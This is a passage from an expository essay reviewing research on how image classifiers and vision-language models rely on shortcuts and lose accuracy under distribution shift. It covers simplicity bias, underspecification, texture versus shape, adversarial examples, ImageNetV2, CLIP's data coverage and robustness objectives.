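To test whether the statistical skew affects real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each picture in a dataset. They added an artificial feature (in one version, a coloured line) that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so it can't create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the repeated data relied more on the artificial feature than networks trained on the balanced data.

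### Simplicity bias

The background in those examples is no simpler than the shape, but in photographs it usually is simpler, because detecting a patch of green takes less computation than detecting the outline of a cow. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when features differ in this way in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A simple feature needs one piece, while a complex feature that puts the classes in five alternating bands needs four.

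Shah and colleagues trained a network on data in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. They then shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label, to see whether the network depended on it. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but did not change when they shuffled all 249 complex ones. The network could have learned the complex features, since networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy.

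Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned only the digits, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained without the digits. More surprisingly, networks relied on a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time even when complex features were always right. They reached about 95% accuracy on new data from the same source, so the bias towards simple features lowered their accuracy even without a distribution shift.

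It is unclear how extreme the bias is on ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the evidence comes from partly artificial datasets, because it is hard to define separate features in real ones. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the misleading features in real data tend to be the simple ones.

### Equal test scores, different rules

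D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two networks with the same design and the same data often pick up different shortcuts, contrary to what the account so far suggests. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an ordinary test set but differ in other ways.

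Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of cases grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people whom each infected person infects per day, and D is how many days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. Early data can't distinguish these two epidemics, but in the standard model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of one and under 5% at the peak of the other. A program that fits the early data will return one of the many possible pairs, and which one depends on the values it started from.

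D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. All scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score was almost no help in predicting its score. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

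Ten copies of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease also differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. For each version, they measured the correlation between how strongly it associated professions with women and the actual share of women in those professions. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the versions were almost equally good at judging similarity.

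Underspecification is a different problem from the one with surgical ink, another of their examples. Doctors had drawn around skin lesions that they thought were cancerous, so the ink carried information that the skin might not, and the most accurate model for that dataset had to use it. Every copy will then have the same defect, and only different data or a different objective can remove it. With underspecification, some copies may be fine, but the ordinary test set can't show which.

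### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about image networks is that they rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up their analysis of a picture from small patches, classified the same pictures. The score is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all those that matched either the shape or the texture.

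| Who or what chose | Year | Shape choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2018 | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 2018 | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 2018 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 2018 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 2018 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 2018 | 81% |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 87% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2024 | about 60% |
| Vision-language models, answering questions | 2024 | 52.9–73.8% |

The repainted photographs were ImageNet pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had redone in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The same network design learned to use shape when trained on them, so the design had not prevented this before. On ordinary ImageNet, a network has little need to use shape. A network that could only examine patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

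Later work has weakened the claim about texture considerably. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that texture took up more of the mixed pictures than shape because it also filled the background, and that people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting the two against each other. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, left it with 28%. After the shuffling, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%.

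Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score as well. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could give any category they were trained on as an answer, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21%, so it usually matched neither. I would therefore not put much weight on the exact percentages in the table. Even so, the standard CNNs of the 2010s depended much more than people do on small-scale detail being intact.

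The newer models in the table are closer to people. ViT-22B, an image network introduced in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), scores 87% according to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023). Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, often process the picture with CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions, or something similar. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that vision-language models scored 61.6% on average, and that rewording the question could move one model's score between 49% and 72%.

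### Adversarial examples

The panda image in Chollet's essay, which a network classified as a gibbon, is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the loss, as training does for each parameter, and then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks make such mistakes because they have learned real patterns in the data. On this account, photographs contain many faint patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. Training rewards anything predictive, so networks use these patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. An attacker can then reverse the patterns with a change too small to notice.

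Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
2. They changed its label to "cat". To a person it still looked like a dog with the wrong label.
3. They did this to the whole training set and trained a new network on the result.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

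The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats, because the new network learned something useful from them. It got 63.3% right when the new labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, each class always received the label of one particular other class, so anything a person could see in the pictures pointed to a wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right.

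This also explains why an alteration made to fool one network often fools others, because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. But it does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed some from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test of usefulness, which is whether a network can learn good general representations of pictures from non-robust features alone. It concludes that, by this test, non-robust features are less useful than ordinary ones.

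*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, which predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

So adversarial examples do not show that networks understand nothing. A network that makes these mistakes has learned true regularities in its data, including some that people miss. It may still lack what people mean by knowing what a cat is, because a pattern that identifies cats in one collection of photographs may not identify them in another. Shortcuts in general are weak evidence of a total lack of understanding, since animals take them too. In an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues recount, rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart similar colours, despite their poor colour vision, but they were actually using the smell of the paint.

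### Biases in large pretrained models

More data and larger models have not removed the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reaches this conclusion by comparing the design of 194 CLIP-type models with their accuracy on the group of pictures where each did worst. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a modern version of the cow on grass, in which models report objects that are absent from a picture because those objects often appear in similar scenes. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still mostly relied on texture when it conflicted with shape, and using language during training shifted them towards shape.

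Learning the usual colours of objects can also lead a model to misreport the colour it is shown. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures of objects in the wrong colour. When the pictures were clear, the models reported the colour shown in 64 to 79% of them.

The broadest comparison with people comes from Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They combined different objects in one picture in seven ways and asked which option best described it. More than 54,000 people took part. Some of the results were:

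| Choice | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rather than the word written over it | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Coarse, blurry content rather than fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Left picture rather than right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |

These questions have no right answer, so a model that answers differently from people is not necessarily wrong. The difference matters when a task requires one kind of information and the model uses another. Instructions could sometimes solve this problem. All three models went by the written word over 98% of the time when told to, but Gemma-4-12B chose the coarse content only 56.5% of the time when told to go by that. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the cues models often failed to use when instructed were hard to recover from the output of the model's image-processing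 part, so the language part may have received little information about them.

The models had no common profile, and sizes within one family sometimes differed more than families did. Among the Qwen3.5 models alone, the share of choices for the object over the written word ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. All the models had downloadable weights and at most 38 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest closed models of 2026.

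## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose on slightly different pictures?

Chollet's claim that a network's outputs stop making sense when inputs differ "even slightly" from the training data is easy to test on pictures. Since 2018, researchers have measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when a picture moves by one pixel, when a new test set is built the same way as the original, when noise or snow covers the object, and when the pictures come from another hospital. The losses range from about three percentage points to all the accuracy the network had gained from training. How large a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much accuracy the network loses.

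### Moving the picture by one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks on pairs of almost identical pictures. They cropped a random square from an ImageNet photograph, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square one pixel diagonally to get the second picture. The network's top label changed in about 5 to 14% of pairs. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed in up to about 30% of pairs.

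These figures count every changed answer, including those that went from wrong to right, so average accuracy need not fall. They still show that small changes to a familiar picture can change a classifier's output greatly.

The result is odd because a convolutional network applies the same detectors at every position, so moving the picture should only move their responses. But to save computation, these networks keep the responses at only some positions, for example every second one. A detector that responds only when a whisker is exactly at its centre then misses whiskers on odd-numbered pixels. In one of the networks, the deep layers keep one position in 60 along each axis, so only one shift in 3,600 should leave the result exactly unchanged. Engineers also train networks on randomly shifted pictures, but Azulay and Weiss found that this helps only with pictures very similar to the training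 pictures, and a small photograph on a black background is too different from them.

Much larger training sets have only partly reduced the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a random one-pixel shift changed the label in 2.4% of cases for DINOv2, a model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. The figure was 5.6% for an open version of CLIP, about the same as for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also found a simple remedy, which is to score every possible crop of the picture with a fixed formula and classify only the highest-scoring one. A shifted picture contains nearly all the same crops, so the same one usually scores highest. With this method, the most damaging one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label in 1.3% of cases instead of 6.6%, but the model's accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

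### A new test set from the old recipe

Image classifiers can lose accuracy even on new pictures meant to match the old ones. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's test pictures. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on the new one, ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 photographs. The accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a similar copy of CIFAR-10, the best model lost only 2.9 points.

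Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This suggests that the drop in accuracy didn't happen because engineers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on the old set. If it had, recent models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They had recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the category in question. From one pool of correctly labelled photographs, they could raise or lower the models' scores just by choosing differently:

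| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The new pictures matched the originals less closely than the first row suggests. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so some unclear photographs got a high selection frequency by luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as coins that always land heads, but they are still fair. With 40 workers per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for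 this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

Some of the drop also comes from how answers are scored. Many photographs show several things, but the standard method counts only one label as correct. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that 315 models lost roughly 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, and noticeably less when any valid label counted.

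The new pictures were harder for the networks of the time but not for careful people, so the drop can't be dismissed as measurement error. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five trained people label both sets and allowed for several correct labels. The people were equally accurate on both, while every model did worse on the new one. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found that the best models had since beaten the best human labeller's 97.4% on the original ImageNet over all categories, although people were still slightly better at objects.

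### The accuracy line

On a graph of new accuracy against old accuracy, the models that Recht and colleagues tested lie almost on a straight line:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found similar lines for several other natural shifts when they ran 204 models under 213 test conditions. They used the line to define effective robustness:

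effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

If a model gets 80% on ImageNet, the line predicts 68.6% on ImageNetV2. A model that gets 71% instead has an effective robustness of 2.4 points. A second model gets 85% on ImageNet and 73% on ImageNetV2. It is more accurate on both sets, but the line predicts 74.2% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is about −1.2 points. Its higher ImageNetV2 score comes only from its higher general accuracy.

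By this measure, most techniques meant to make networks robust did not help on natural photographs. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, which beat the line by one or two points. Effective robustness can also mislead when accuracy falls. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that counted the worst result among several neighbouring video frames, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same networks without that training.

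Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same linear pattern in more than 3,000 models, including some that were not neural networks. Training longer, changing the settings or adding data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. The line fits best after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, to each accuracy.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way in which such a line could arise. Give every picture a difficulty and every model a skill. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

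accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

A new test set that is harder by a fixed amount, with the same spread, lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same constant for every model. A constant of 0.34 gives a good fit to the published scores:

| Model | ImageNet | Calculated for ImageNetV2 | Measured on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, a method older than deep learning | 35.1% | 23.5% | 24.1% |
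| AlexNet | 56.5% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.9% | 72.2% |

Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation. If something like it is right, the networks' outputs still made sense on ImageNetV2, but a larger share of the pictures were of the kind that the networks already tended to misclassify.

### Noise, blur and snow

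Deliberate damage to the picture has more varied effects. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. A network's score for one kind is

100 × its total error over the five strengths ÷ AlexNet's total error over the same five

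and the average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means that it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. It is easy to misread this as an error rate of 76.7%.

On clean pictures, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors. Much of this advantage disappeared on damaged pictures, though the amount varied with the type of damage. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness was changed, but 89% as many when the pictures were blurred as if seen through frosted glass.

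Taori and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions and similar artificial shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to new photographs. The accuracy line is also less reliable for artificially corrupted pictures. Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect line for small CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog, but not for the same pictures with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount.

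### Other viewpoints, backgrounds and hospitals

ObjectNet (2019), the collection of everyday objects in unusual settings, shares 113 categories with ImageNet. In tests by Taori and colleagues, models' accuracy on ObjectNet again rose almost in a straight line with their accuracy on ImageNet (r² = 0.95). They note that another researcher had found faulty labels in ObjectNet, but that accuracy still dropped substantially after allowing for them. Alcorn, Li and colleagues reported in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool networks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), rotating the whole picture by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of networks trained against adversarial examples by 50%.

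Unexpected backgrounds also cause errors in some vision-language models. *ORIC* (2025) tested whether models could detect an object in a scene where it did not belong, and whether they could tell that an object was absent when the scene suggested it. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model, was right about 59% of the present objects and 77% of the absent ones, while Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" every time.

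One task in *WILDS* is to name the animals in wildlife camera photographs from new sites, where the angle, lighting and background differ. Among models first trained on ImageNet, performance at new sites had a fairly clear linear relationship with performance at familiar ones, with an R² of 0.88. The relationship was weaker among models without that training, with an R² of 0.54.

Accuracy was much harder to predict when the images came from a new hospital. The task was to say whether a small piece of lymph node tissue contained a tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. The differences remained large when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random starting parameters were not the whole cause. Training on more strongly varied pictures reduced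 the differences. The shift between hospitals came largely from differences in staining and imaging, which fits Aguilar and colleagues' finding that converting every image to one set of dye colours helped.

The line can even slope downwards, meaning that models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse on shifted data. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), this can happen when the training set contains both wrong labels and features that have nothing to do with the answer, because a network may use the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels.

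### People and networks on the same distorted pictures

These losses are surprising only if people do better on the same pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people in a laboratory with three networks, using pictures distorted in 12 ways. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. People and networks did about equally well when the colours changed or disappeared. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur or rotation. As noise increased, the networks also began to favour particular answers, and ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

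Networks trained on any one distortion became better than people at recognising images with that distortion. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two look much the same to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

This result is the best support for Chollet's wording, but it also shows that if "slightly" means a change that looks small to a person, his claim is true of only some changes. The networks lost little accuracy when pictures went from colour to grey, which anyone would notice, but failed completely when one kind of grain was swapped for a similar one.

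By 2021 the best networks had largely caught up with people in accuracy on distorted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of these pictures. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, had trained on 300 million pictures and got 82.9% right, compared with 55.9% for ResNet-50. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets. People remained ahead on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. They had only a fifth of a second to see each picture, so they might have done better with more time.

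The networks reached this accuracy by making different mistakes. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of pictures by chance alone, either because both are right or because both are wrong. Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

Error consistency is 0 if two sets of errors coincide no more than by chance and 1 if they coincide completely. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.28. Noisy Student was far more accurate than ResNet-50 but less consistent with people, at 0.17 against 0.21. A network can therefore match people's accuracy under noise and still fail on a picture that people would recognise. Networks of different designs tended to fail on the same pictures.

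### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Many older tests no longer test models on unfamiliar pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that blur and digital damage are common on the web, so models trained on web pictures have already seen them. It therefore introduces new distortions, which were harder for the models than those in ImageNet-C. Human observers judged 11,400 pictures in a laboratory, and the best models often outperformed even the best of them. Error consistency between people and models was still low, ranging from 0 to 0.4.

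For vision-language models, image quality seems to matter less than it did for the networks of 2018. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes these models as sensitive to corruption, but notes that mild corruption sometimes raises their accuracy. It also warns that models give almost the same answer to many questions in broad tests however damaged the picture is, so an average can hide weaknesses. The accuracy line may not hold for these models, since *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 kinds of corruption in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

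Models lose more accuracy when the content of the picture is unusual. *OODBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations old, with yes-or-no questions. It answered 86.7% correctly on ordinary pictures, 74.9% on one set of unusual pictures and 58.9% on a harder set, where guessing would give 50%. A Gemini model got 57% on the harder set, and 69% when prompted to reason before answering.

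*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) traces a decade of models that describe pictures. The earlier models misidentified objects much more often in difficult scenes than in ordinary photographs, but such errors became rarer over time. Pictures that contradict common sense remain hard. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026), most models correctly named the colour of an object in such pictures only about 30% of the time, although the pictures can be clear and a person could answer just by looking.

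## Does broader training data make models generalise further?

A model may pass an old distribution-shift test because it learned something that carries over to unfamiliar pictures, or because its training data contained pictures like those in the test. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but a training set of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web includes millions of drawings. If those drawings explain why a network trained on them passes a test on sketches, the training distribution has grown to include the test, and the network still generalises only locally.

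### How CLIP learns from captions

The best-studied case is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, they searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, so that software can measure how similar the two lists are. Training takes 32,768 pairs at a time, which allows about a billion possible pairings of a picture with a caption, only 32,768 of them correct. For each picture, the model gives its own caption the probability

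exp(k × similarity to its own caption) ÷ sum over all captions in the batch of exp(k × similarity to that caption)

where k is a number that the model also learns. Gradient descent raises this probability, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to pictures. This is contrastive training, because each correct pair competes with all the wrong ones.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and picking the most similar caption. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures. On seven test sets with natural distribution shifts, CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted pictures by up to 75%, far more than years of work on robustness techniques had achieved.

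Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, about three years' progress at the time, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted pictures. They did not know why, but suggested that the extra accuracy might have come from patterns specific to ImageNet.

Radford and colleagues also reported that CLIP classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels, a far simpler method. They searched the training data and found almost no pictures resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization", and that it was naive to hope that a large enough dataset would put everything inside the training distribution.

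### Which ingredient made CLIP robust?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, their distribution, the captions used in training, the captions used to classify, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures as the sole cause, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness (accuracy on shifted data above what accuracy on ordinary test data predicts).

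To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained one set of models on the pictures with these captions and another on the same pictures with class labels. The two sets of models had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

They also ran the reverse test, keeping a varied set of pictures and removing nearly all the language. They first trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted pictures, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Changing the wording of the captions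 used for classification brought no real gain either, nor did contrastive training on ImageNet itself.

That left the distribution of the training pictures as the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let engineers use varied pictures that nobody has sorted into categories. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP improved robustness mainly on natural shifts, and generally did no better than standard models on the other kinds of shift tested.

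### Taking the test out of the training data

Fang and colleagues did not establish whether variety itself helps, or whether varied data simply include images like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. About 3.1% of the sketches in a standard test had near duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of sketches with a near-exact copy in LAION, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

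For each test sketch, researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to get about 14%. Close matches to the test sketches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

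The deletions left many other drawings in the data, however. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), most of the same researchers removed the whole style. They hand-labelled thousands of pictures as natural images or as "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 deletions turned out to be renditions. They then trained CLIP models on equally large datasets of 57 million pictures and tested them on cleaned test sets:

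| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition tests, a model trained on natural images without renditions was about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random sample, but it was no less accurate on natural images. The ratio on renditions hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, though the original CLIP was trained on seven times as many pictures as their largest run.

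Most of CLIP's success on drawings therefore came from having seen drawings. Still, 17.8% is far better than guessing, so training on photographs did help with drawings. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

### Common and rare concepts

Coverage is a matter of degree, since a dataset can contain a million dogs and a dozen wormsnakes. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in the training data of CLIP models and image generators. For the main count, a picture had to show the concept and its caption had to mention it. Across models and datasets, they found roughly

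accuracy on a concept = a + b × log(number of training pictures of it)

with different constants a and b for each model. Each tenfold increase in pictures thus adds the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes 100,000 and reaching 70% takes a million. The relation persisted after they removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests.

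More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Collecting another dataset from the web may not help much, because concepts that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others too. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and found that 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

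Frequency may not cause all of this difference, because many rare concepts are species that look much like other species and would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of pictures.

### Objectives meant to produce robustness

Other researchers have tried to get more out of the same data by changing what training minimises. Their methods need data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Let R₁ to Rₘ be a model's average losses in m training environments. Ordinary training minimises their sum, if the environments are equally large. The alternatives are:

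| Method | What training minimises | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group optimisation (group DRO) | The largest of R₁, …, Rₘ | The data in use are a mixture of the training environments |
| Risk extrapolation (V-REx) | R₁ + … + Rₘ + β × variance of R₁, …, Rₘ | Shifts in use resemble the differences between training environments, but may be larger |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | R₁ + … + Rₘ, using only features for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment | Such features exist, and the training environments differ enough to reveal them |

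In one experiment with coloured digits, a model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Shape gives the right label at most 75% of the time. Colour gives it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

Ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour rather than shape, because the colour rule has an average error of 15% and the shape rule has an error of 25%. Worst-group optimisation does the same, because the colour rule's error is at most 20% in any training environment. This method is designed for test data that is a mixture of the training environments. The loss on such a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on those environments, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The test data here is not such a mixture, so its loss can exceed that limit.

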